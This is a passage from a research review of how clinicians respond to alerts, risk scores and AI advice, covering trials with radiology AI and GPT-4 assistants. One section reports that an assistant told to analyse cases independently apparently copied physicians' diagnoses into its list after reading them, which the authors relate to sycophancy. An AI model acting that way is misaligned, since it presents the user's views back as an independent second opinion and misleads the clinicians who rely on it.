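Family doctors make similar complaints. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies from five countries. The doctors valued alerts as a safety net in busy clinics, but found them too numerous, disruptive and often inaccurate. In two of the British studies, doctors also feared that computer recommendations would override their training, experience and knowledge of the patient. This fear is distinct from fatigue, and better-targeted alerts might not remove it, because a doctor can resent being overruled even when the recommendation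 is accurate.

### Ranking alerts and sending them to someone else

Designers have tried to win back attention by changing how alerts look, what they require and who receives them. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, compared such designs across 39 studies. Prescribers were least likely to accept the most common design, a pop-up that interrupts their work. Designers had improved on it in three main ways:

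- **Tiers:** the alert shows how serious the danger is, and minor warnings may appear without a pop-up.
- **Shortcuts:** the pop-up offers a common correction, such as a lower dose, at one click.
- **Override reasons:** the prescriber has to justify going ahead.

None of these appeared to raise acceptance. The only change that did was sending alerts to the person best placed to deal with them, usually a pharmacist, who could then contact the prescriber.

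This result rests on little evidence. Studies that count clicks in the pop-up can't be compared with studies that search the patient's record for a later change, because searching the record finds about twice as many acceptances. In one study, acceptance was 18% when measured by clicks and 47% when measured from the record. Hussain and colleagues therefore compared only the 22 studies that had searched the record. Fifteen of these used pop-ups for prescribers, and only four sent alerts to pharmacists, mostly about antibiotics or doses for patients with weak kidneys.

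Hussain and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist might succeed where software fails partly because prescribers may take advice better when someone delivers it tactfully, and partly because software struggles to work out what is relevant to a particular patient. The comparison can't separate these explanations, since a pharmacist who drops the irrelevant alerts would raise the acceptance rate of the rest even if her tact had no effect.

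The review may also be unfair to tiers. Tiers are meant to make clinicians notice severe alerts, possibly at the expense of mild ones, so they can succeed without raising the overall acceptance rate. Hussain and colleagues left out studies that changed a whole system but reported acceptance only for the most urgent alerts, because the researchers who ran those studies might have picked their best results. This precaution is sensible, but it could also exclude evidence that tiers work as intended. Khan and Schnipper cite a study in which ranking interaction alerts by severity increased acceptance of both severe and moderate ones.

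Newton and colleagues report that junior doctors in Australia welcomed having to give a reason for overriding important alerts, because it made them at least skim the text. Clinicians in other studies often picked a meaningless reason, so the requirement probably works only if it is rare.

### Blocking the order

A stronger measure is to block the prescription. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a trial published in 2010, on orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking the two together makes bleeding much more likely, and Strom called this one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre. The software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers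 called this a "nearly hard stop".

Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Alerts | Desired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |

The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical. After six months, the board stopped the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, but Penn Medicine states that none of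 the four was harmed.

If clinicians in the blocked group had responded like those under usual practice, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore prevented roughly 85 orders, and it is known to have delayed treatment for four patients. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled and how many needed both drugs, and the outcome measure captured neither. Every dropped order counted as a success, including those of the four patients whose treatment was late. The result is also not evidence that clinicians became better at recognising which patients were at risk.

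The low figure for usual practice also makes the benefit of involving pharmacists somewhat less certain. The ten-minute limit may have excluded changes that clinicians made later, after talking to the pharmacist. Hussain and colleagues left blocking alerts out of their comparison because they wanted to know how prescribers respond when free to choose.

### Ignoring an alert without disagreeing with it

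Clinicians with alert fatigue reject alerts because they see so many irrelevant ones, which can happen even if they don't resist being contradicted. A doctor who dismisses a vaccine reminder unread may agree that the patient should have the vaccine. Other alerts reach someone who didn't make the decision. A junior doctor in Newton's study explained that "someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it".

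Some differences in behaviour are harder to attribute to fatigue. In the New York clinics, physicians and nurse practitioners both accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, but nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely to accept them, even after adjustment for the number of alerts and how sick their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely, or defer to the software because they have less training in pharmacology. If the second explanation is right, clinicians' confidence in their own knowledge affects how they respond to alerts.

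The Pennsylvania trial is more telling. It produced only 342 alerts among nearly 2,000 clinicians in six months, so most of them never saw one. Yet clinicians under usual practice went ahead after 86.5% of their alerts. Repetition of this particular warning can't explain that, and neither can a lack of evidence that the drug interaction was dangerous. The clinicians may have been tired of other alerts, though, and some of their patients did need both drugs.

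## Experiments on how far clinicians move toward contradicting advice

An alert log doesn't record what the clinician believed before the alert appeared, but experimenters can ask. In the basic design, a clinician records an initial judgment about a written case or an image, sees the advice, and then records a final judgment. The experimenters usually know the right answer, or have an agreed substitute for it, so they can also tell whether the clinician moved toward it.

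When the judgment is a number, the usual measure is weight of advice, which is the change in the clinician's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. A doctor who moves from 10% to 22% after seeing a score of 30% has a weight of 0.6. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. A doctor who starts at 10%, sees 11% and ends on 12% has a weight of 2, though she has barely changed her mind. Researchers therefore usually count weights above 1 as 1 and negative weights as 0.

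People without medical training tend to give advice too little weight. Pálfi and colleagues cite experiments on general knowledge, forecasting and visual estimates in which the weight was rarely near 0.5 and often between 0.2 and 0.3. In one series of experiments, people gave advice from an algorithm somewhat more weight, 0.35 to 0.45. But when the same researchers recruited national security professionals, the weight was only 0.15 to 0.30.

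### Family doctors and a cancer-risk score

The 157 family doctors who used the QCancer score moved further than this. Pálfi and colleagues report an average weight of 0.54. Their first estimates differed from the score by 16.5 percentage points on average, and the doctors' final estimates differed by 6.4 points.

Doctors ignored the score completely (a weight of 0) in 29% of responses and adopted it exactly (a weight of 1) in 27%. They rarely moved about halfway toward it, with only 12% of responses having a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The average weight of 0.54 therefore comes largely from combining complete refusals with complete acceptances, and it would be a poor prediction of what a doctor does with any one patient.

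Doctors gave advice only slightly less weight when it was further from their own view. When the gap was small, each extra point of disagreement moved them by a further 0.78 points. At a gap of 40 points, the fitted curve gives a further 0.62. This doesn't fit a theory of persuasion which predicts that people dismiss advice very far from their own view, and so move less toward it than toward advice at a moderate distance. On the fitted curve, movement would start to fall only at a gap of nearly 200 points, which is impossible on a percentage scale.

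This differs from what doctors have said about themselves. In an earlier study cited by Pálfi and colleagues, 15 family doctors used a cancer-risk tool in consultations with actors, and the experienced doctors said they ignored it when it conflicted with their judgment. The study didn't measure how much the tool influenced them.

Although the doctors were unusually receptive to the advice, their weight of 0.54 was probably still too low. The written cases contained only facts that QCancer uses, so the best weight was probably close to 1. Half of the doctors were told that the algorithm came from the records of 2.5 million patients and was right about 90% of the time in telling cancer patients from others, but this made no detectable difference.

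The doctors had volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms, so they may have been more receptive than their colleagues. But making a first estimate may also have anchored them, so that they changed their answers less than they otherwise would have.

Dermatologists moved less readily in an older experiment with yes-or-no decisions. In *Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005), 52 dermatologists judged 25 images of skin lesions and decided whether to cut each one out. They then saw a computer's opinion and could revise their own, which they did in 24% of the cases where the two disagreed. Dreiseitl and Binder took this as a sign that physicians are quite susceptible to software, but a switching rate can't show this without a count of how often the computer was right.

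### Radiologists and an AI more accurate than most of them

The most detailed experiment on this question comes from economists. In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read the chest X-rays of 324 former patients. For each patient, a radiologist used a slider to rate how likely a condition was and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

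The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental setup, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, both, or neither. The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each medical condition, but it used only the image.

Agarwal and colleagues used three designs because each has a weakness.

| Design | Radiologists | Procedure | Weakness |
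|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition | No radiologist reads the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients four times each, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without AI, then again with it | A second reading might differ even without AI |

The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the clinical history, as the right answer. By this standard the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participants. A perfect combination of the AI prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

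Seeing the AI's predictions moved participants' estimates 18.3% closer to those predictions on average, but didn't make the estimates more accurate. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, so the participants were able to use new information.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs. It works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form:

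log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence in the AI prediction) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The evidence in the AI prediction is the logarithm of how often the AI gives such a prediction for patients who have the condition, divided by how often it does so for patients who don't. An ideal reasoner would set both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 if she first removed from the AI's evidence anything she had already taken into account. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, a form of advice discounting.

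In the model that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without. If this evidence is entirely new, she should multiply her odds by four and reach 50%. With the estimated weights, she reaches about 30%.

The radiologists' weight of 0.26 isn't comparable with the family doctors' 0.54. Weight of advice measures movement between two percentages, while *b* measures how much of the AI's evidence the radiologist uses. The two numbers therefore don't show that radiologists are half as open to advice as family doctors.

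Stated distrust doesn't seem to explain the neglect. The radiologists had studied the AI's record and 50 examples of its predictions before they started, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Randomly assigning some of them a bonus for accuracy didn't significantly change the results.

### Why accuracy did not rise

Neglect of the AI's advice can't explain the flat accuracy by itself, because underweighting good advice reduces its benefit but can't make it harmful. A radiologist who should raise her estimate from 20% to 50% but stops at 30% is still closer to the right answer than she was. If she changes a decision as a result, an ideal reasoner would have changed it too.

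Yet the AI made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range, though it helped when it was confident that a condition was absent. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a second error, treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading. Both are based on the same X-ray, so a shadow that worries the radiologist usually raises the AI's prediction too. If she treats that prediction as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice.

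The same error can even lead a radiologist to adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, her own reading gives this patient a 60% chance of having it, and the AI predicts 30%. Taken alone, 30% looks like evidence for the condition because it is three times the usual rate, so under the estimated weights she would raise her estimate to about 67%. But the AI usually gives a high prediction for patients she rates at 60%, so a prediction of only 30% may be a reason to lower her estimate.

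In the data, this happened when the AI prediction was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted readings by how a radiologist who ignored the overlap would respond. The table shows how seeing the AI prediction changed the radiologists' actual error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response of someone who ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error |
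|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Moves the right way, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Moves the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The AI greatly improved a quarter of the readings and slightly worsened the rest, so the average change across all readings was almost exactly zero.

The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and the researchers didn't register this model in advance. They also used the average opinion of five experts as the right answer, which it may not be, though the main results held under several other definitions. The finding that radiologists underweight the AI is more secure than the exact weight. In two alternative models, which assume that radiologists do allow for the overlap, the AI's weight was 0.23 and 0.49 and the radiologist's own weight was about 1, but these models fitted the data much worse.

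If the explanation is right, persuading radiologists to trust the AI more wouldn't be enough, because they would also give more weight to evidence they had already counted. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct the errors, it is better to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

### Pathologists whose mistakes the AI shared

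Advice can also be close to the clinician's first judgment because both are wrong in the same way. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this in 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged the same 20 images twice, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen.

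The researchers kept only cases where both of the expert's estimates were off by more than five points. They then compared cases where the AI estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate with cases where it was further away.

| AI estimate | Weight on the expert's first estimate | Weight on the AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Far from the first estimate | 0.47 | 0.43 |

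Rosbach and colleagues interpret the difference as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Under this interpretation, the experts gave the AI's advice more weight when it agreed with their mistake.

The case selection makes this conclusion doubtful. Suppose the true figure is 40%, an expert's first estimate is 70%, and the AI estimate is 42%. If she accepts the AI's figure, her final answer is nearly right, so the researchers drop the case. If she stays at 70%, they keep it. This removes many cases from the "far" group in which experts wisely followed the AI, so the weight they gave its advice looks smaller than it was. The "close" group loses no such cases, because it includes only cases in which the AI was wrong too. At least some of the difference in the table would appear even if the experts had no preference for advice that agreed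 with them.

A simpler measure, the average share of the gap that the experts closed, differed much less between close advice (0.55) and distant advice (0.49). Even this difference is uncertain, because people's estimates vary from one reading to the next, and when the gap is only a few points, that variation can look like a large response to the advice. The researchers had no second reading without AI, so they could not measure this variation.

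Time pressure gave a clearer result. For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They relied on the AI more when hurried, and the average share of the gap they closed rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The researchers had expected hurried experts to fall back on their own first opinions.

Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure weakened confirmation bias. Their evidence is that the experts' final estimates depended less on how far the AI's estimates were from their first ones. But the same result could occur if hurried experts gave more weight to all advice, whether or not it agreed with them. The countdown also only roughly imitates a pathologist's working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

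### Physicians who follow wrong advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite of discounting. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have less training in it. Each participant saw eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis beside the image. The suggestion was right in six cases and wrong in two randomly chosen ones. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI system.

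Among the radiologists, 28% followed the wrong advice both times and 28% rejected it both times. For the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. This implies that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong suggestions and the other physicians about 62%. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it did.

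Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who followed both wrong suggestions as susceptible. Each physician saw only two such cases, so following both is weak evidence of a stable trait. If every radiologist had tossed a coin for each suggestion, 25% would have followed both and 25% neither, which is close to what happened.

It's also unclear how many of these physicians the advice misled. They didn't record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, and nobody read the X-rays without it. Some of the cases involved places where doctors often miss disease, such as behind the heart, so some of the physicians would probably have been wrong anyway. The question may also have encouraged agreement, because it asked participants whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis and required an alternative only from those who didn't.

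The experiment also contains evidence that physicians discounted good advice. Gaube and colleagues report that accuracy was about 40% higher with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and 38% higher among less specialised physicians. If these are percentage points, as the rest of their figures support, radiologists accepted about 90% of the right suggestions and the less specialised physicians about 75%. Over all eight cases, radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the less specialised physicians about 66%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. The less specialised physicians followed most of the bad advice, but they rejected so much good advice that they scored lower than that.

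*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can learn from their own results that a system is wrong. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity to it. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

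The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians could have discovered this by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group, but they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the evidence. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

A label like this can affect treatment in a way that makes the label look correct. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 15 of the 30 others. She would expect about 18 recoveries in the first group and 13 or 14 in the second. The first group recovered more often only because she treated more of them, but the difference makes the AI look right.

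The physicians may have been more reasonable than this suggests. If a physician treats half of each group, chance will often make the drug look 20 points more effective in one group than in the other. A physician who trusted the label somewhat at the start could reasonably still have some trust in it after 60 patients. Failing to notice that a drug is useless is harder to excuse. A label such as "highly sensitive" implies that the drug works, but Vinas and colleagues had told the physicians that its effectiveness was unproven. They also didn't give the physicians the patients' symptoms or test results, so the physicians couldn't use medical knowledge to spot a wrong label.

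### Whether the order of judgment explains the difference

Clinicians may discount advice after they have committed to a view but defer to advice they see first, which would reconcile these results. One plausible reason is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to whichever figure they have in mind first. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis on the screen also leads physicians to look for features that fit it. They note that doctors usually review a case themselves before consulting a colleague.

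In a recent experiment, Orson Xu of Columbia University and his colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnose skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, participants deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Even physicians did this, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model.

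The summary doesn't give the size of the effect or separate deference to right advice from deference to wrong advice. The distinction matters because seeing the advice first could improve a clinician's accuracy if the AI is better than she is.

Order does a poor job of explaining the differences between the other experiments.

| Experiment | When the advice appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pálfi and colleagues | Straight after the doctor's own estimate | Average weight of 0.54, high for this kind of study |
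| Dreiseitl and Binder | After the doctor's own decision | Doctors switched in 24% of disagreements |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With the image, two weeks after the expert's own estimate | Experts closed about half of the gap |
| Agarwal and colleagues | With the X-ray in designs 1 and 2, after a first reading in design 3 | Radiologists gave the AI too little weight |
| Gaube and colleagues | With the X-ray | Physicians accepted 50% to 62% of wrong advice |
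| Vinas and colleagues | Before each decision | Physicians trusted meaningless labels |

Under this explanation, the family doctors should have resisted the score because they had just typed in their own estimates, but they gave it more weight than people usually give to advice. The radiologists' results are even harder to reconcile with the explanation. About 70% of the paired readings from which Agarwal and colleagues estimated their weights come from the second design, in which the AI prediction appeared alongside the X-ray and the radiologist had often not yet read that patient without it. Radiologists in that position should have deferred to the AI, but the estimates show that radiologists gave its predictions too little weight.

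Gaube and colleagues also showed radiologists a chest X-ray and advice together, and concluded that physicians rely on advice too much. The timing was the same in both experiments, so it can't explain their opposite conclusions. The form of the advice may have mattered, since Gaube's participants saw a definite diagnosis with supporting written findings, while Agarwal's saw a probability.

The conclusions also conflict less than they appear to. Gaube and colleagues counted how often physicians accepted wrong advice, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to all advice, whether right or wrong. A clinician who can't tell which advice to follow can do badly on both measures. Gaube's less specialised physicians had this difficulty, and Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average but moved too far, or the wrong way, in some of their readings.

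### Expertise and confidence as rival explanations

Expertise in the particular task seems to protect against wrong advice. In Gaube's experiment, radiologists accepted less wrong advice than other physicians did. Columbia DBMI reports that in Xu's experiment, primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. Xu interprets this as experts checking an explanation against what they know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. This fits an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) with 257 medical students, in which explanations improved the students' diagnoses when the algorithm was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

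Years of practice predict less well how clinicians respond to advice. Dreiseitl and Binder found that more experienced dermatologists changed their minds less often, but the relationship was slight. Gaube and colleagues found that years of practice didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their own data in which neither a radiologist's characteristics nor her accuracy without AI predicted how much the AI would help her.

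A less expert clinician should give good advice more weight, so moving further toward it isn't necessarily a fault.

The evidence for an effect of confidence is more consistent. Dreiseitl and Binder's dermatologists were less likely to follow the computer when they were sure of their first diagnosis. Pálfi and colleagues found that family doctors moved less when they had given a narrower range around their first estimate. But this second result may be partly because doctors who gave narrow ranges had less room to move. A doctor who estimates a risk of 3% will usually give a narrow range, and if the score is 1%, she can move only two points toward it. The researchers compared the range with the number of points moved, without adjusting for the gap between the first estimate and the score.

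Resisting advice when confident is sensible if confidence is a good sign of being right, and for the radiologists it often seems to have been. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions helped when a radiologist had been unsure and did harm when she had been confident that a condition was absent. Some of this pattern would probably appear without any AI, because a very low estimate is likely to be a little higher on a second reading, which counts as a larger error when the patient doesn't have the condition.

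The effects of confidence and order are also hard to separate. Writing down an answer may make a clinician more confident in it, and order would then have its effect through confidence. To separate the two, researchers would have to randomize the order and measure confidence before the advice appears. But clinicians can't rate their confidence in a diagnosis until they have formed one, so researchers could take this measurement only in the group that judges before seeing the advice.

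## Trials of language-model assistants that contradict the doctor

A language model can explain why its diagnosis fits the patient better than the doctor's, so it might persuade doctors who would ignore a risk score, which comes with little explanation. In an early trial, however, doctors gained almost nothing from having a language model.

### A chatbot that outscored the doctors using it

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google. Each physician had one hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed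 up to three next steps. The graders didn't know which group an answer came from.

The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. When the researchers themselves gave the cases to GPT-4, its median score was 92%.

Doctors may have dismissed the chatbot's answers when these contradicted their own, an explanation that Adam Rodman, a co-author of the trial, later gave in the press. Or they may have used it poorly, for example by asking narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. In the paper, Goh and colleagues offer only the second explanation. They note that a model's answers depend heavily on how the user words the request, and suggest training doctors or giving them ready-made prompts.

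The trial can't confirm either explanation. The researchers didn't record each doctor's diagnosis before she consulted the chatbot, which they would have needed to test whether doctors dismissed its advice. The paper uses the saved chats only to check that physicians had tried the chatbot, and all 22 with surviving transcripts had.

There is slightly more evidence that the physicians used the chatbot poorly. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training. Among physicians who used such tools more than once a month, those with the chatbot scored 5 points higher than those without it. Physicians with less experience of these tools gained nothing. We would expect this pattern if skill with the tools mattered, but the groups were so small that chance could easily explain it.

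The scoring may also account for part of the gap. Each case was worth 19 points, of which 12 were for findings that supported or opposed the three diagnoses and only two were for the final diagnosis. A doctor could accept everything in the chatbot's answers and still score lower than it did because she wrote less of it down. GPT-4's own score came from only 18 answers, three for each case.

A later trial by the same research group, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a better result. In it, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, again with or without GPT-4. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Stanford University's *Study suggests physicians make better decisions with help of AI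 chatbots* reports that physicians with GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone.

These physicians used the same model through the same service, so doctors evidently do sometimes benefit from a chatbot's help. But a management question can have several acceptable answers, so the chatbot could have raised a doctor's score by adding considerations she had missed, without contradicting her.

### Showing doctors where they and the assistant differ

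Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the six diagnostic cases from Goh's trial to 70 other physicians. The assistant was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two workflows. In the assistant-first workflow, physicians could read the assistant's analysis before writing their own. In the doctor-first workflow, they wrote their answers using ordinary resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the assistant.

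The assistant then produced a summary table, which was optional in the assistant-first workflow. The table listed each candidate diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the assistant or both), and the evidence for and against it. Physicians could question the assistant before submitting their final answers.

| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 146 | 75% |
| Doctor first, then assistant | 146 | 82% |
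| Assistant first | 108 | 85% |
| Assistant alone | 30 | 87% to 90%, depending on the passage of the paper |

Physicians scored higher with either workflow than with ordinary resources. The 3-point gap between the workflows could be due to chance, since the researchers planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the assistant-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the doctor-first group.

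After seeing the assistant's analysis, physicians in the doctor-first group raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. These figures don't measure how often physicians relied on the assistant, because an unchanged score could mean that the physician rejected a good correction or needed none.

There was no separate group without AI, so the 75% in the table comes from the doctor-first group's first answers. Those physicians had a second attempt at every case, so some of their 7-point gain may have come from thinking again.

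Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, since unaided physicians in Goh's trial had scored almost the same. But fewer of their participants were using generative AI for the first time (8%, compared with 32% in Goh's trial, by their count). Their trial also had no group using ordinary GPT-4 or the assistant without its summary table, so the value of pointing out disagreements remains unknown. In a tenth of the doctor-first cases, the assistant failed to show the table.

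### When the assistant has read the doctor's answer

The assistant had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. After reading the transcripts, Everett and colleagues suspected that it hadn't. They took 29 sets of diagnoses from the doctor-first group and checked how often all three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the assistant's supposedly independent list. For comparison, they used lists that the assistant had written for the same cases in the other group, without seeing any physician's answers.

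| | Assistant had read the physician's answers | Assistant had not |
|---|---|---|
| All the physician's diagnoses on its list | 48% | 3% |
| All the physician's next steps on its list | 52% | 24% |

Everett and colleagues connect this result with earlier research on sycophancy, but it does not show that the assistant gave up accuracy. The assistant listed five diagnoses, so it could have included the physician's three and still ranked its own leading diagnosis first. The researchers ran this check after the trial, on only two of the six cases.

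The overlap still undermines the assistant as a second opinion. A doctor who finds all her diagnoses on an apparently independent list will reasonably take this as confirmation, even if the assistant has only repeated them. The overlap may also have made the doctor-first workflow less effective, because the assistant offered fewer new ideas. Designers could prevent this by giving the assistant only the case and storing its answer before showing it the doctor's.

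### Citations and the advice they support

CORA, the dermatology assistant that Chanda and colleagues tested, did not receive the physicians' answers, so it could not adjust its advice to suit them. The physicians also answered alone first, which makes it possible to calculate the reliance rates that the other two diagnostic trials lack.

The questions were multiple-choice. Physicians saw the option CORA chose and up to five passages from guidelines and a textbook, with relevant sentences highlighted. CORA gave no argument of its own. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

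Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows how they responded when exactly one of the two answers was right.

| | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All such disagreements | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |
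| Physician judged at least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Physician judged no citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were more willing to accept advice, right or wrong, when they thought a citation supported it. In those cases, they accepted 77% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so they were not much better than chance at telling the two apart. When they saw no support, they accepted 34% of the correct answers and 8% of the wrong ones.

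Perceived support was a useful clue, but physicians gave it too much weight. In these disagreements, CORA was right 84% of the time when the physician saw support and 67% of the time when the physician saw none. Physicians' acceptance rose far more, from 25% without perceived support to 75% with it. When they saw no support, physicians kept their own answer in 56 of 75 disagreements, and CORA was right in 33 of those 56.

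The subgroups are small. The 34.8% resistance rate rests on 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%.

The difference between the subgroups also doesn't prove that citations changed anyone's mind. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer and committing to their own. A physician who already suspected that she was wrong might have found CORA's sources convincing for that reason, and would have switched anyway, while one who was sure of her answer might have dismissed the same sources. Participants were told to judge the sources separately from the answer, but they may not have been able to. No physician saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how many would have switched without them.

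An experiment that Chanda and colleagues cite is better evidence that the mere presence of citations can persuade people. People without expertise said they trusted a language model's answers more when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones. But the experiment measured only stated trust, not decisions.

The study may understate the problem of weak citations in practice. Chanda and colleagues drew the questions from the 45% of their collection for which CORA's search had rated its evidence sufficient. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and those names might have given the passages more authority. On the other hand, participants had to assess every passage, and a busy doctor may not open any of them.

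### Explanations for physicians and for lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin diagnosis, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI tool showed its prediction and confidence either alone or with one of three supports: similar images, a heat map of the image regions that had influenced its prediction, or an explanation written by a language model.

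The written explanations had the largest effects on lay people. Columbia DBMI reports that lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the AI would have to be right more than about 62% of the time to improve their accuracy overall.

The physicians' steady accuracy when the AI was wrong doesn't prove good judgment, because their accuracy would also have stayed steady if they had ignored all advice.

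Chanda's dermatology physicians did worse than Xu's physicians by the same measure. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% before they saw its advice to 34% afterwards. Expertise therefore doesn't always protect a clinician from a well-supported mistake. The type of task may explain the difference, since a physician can check a claim about a visible lesion against the image, while a textbook passage is harder to dispute from memory.

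Other research suggests that explanations make people more likely to agree without improving their judgment. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three experienced doctors assessed a language model's explanations for diagnoses. They agreed with the diagnoses more often after reading the explanations, though the paper put potential errors in the model's output at 5% to 30%. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't prevent the harm.

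Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably protect them from its mistakes either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a language model's mistakes misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Advice before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

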